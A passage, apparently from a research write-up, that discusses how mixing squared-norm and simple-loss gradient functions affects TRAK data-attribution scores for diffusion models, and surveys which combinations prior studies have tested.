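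The mixed combinations, which use the squared norm on only one side, are the most informative. In the earlier two-pixel example, the prediction error was (−0.1, −0.2) and the noise prediction was (0.9, −0.7), which gives a cosine of 0.20. For the best possible denoiser, the two are uncorrelated on average, so an image's simple-loss gradient may have little in common with its own squared-norm gradient. If TRAK works by similarity, mixing the functions should ruin the scores, because even identical images would no longer match. But if the squared norm helps mainly by giving better weights to the training images, a mixed combination could still do well.

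Existing work covers parts of this grid. Zheng and colleagues always changed all three parts together. Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the query's function in one experiment and only the matrix in another. But in the query experiment, both functions were weighted sums of the same single-timestep losses, so both used the prediction error as row weights. *Concept-TRAK* changed the query's function before the training function, but did not test how well either version predicted the results of retraining. The two mixed combinations with the sampled-target matrix would be a good place to start, since that matrix depends on neither function.
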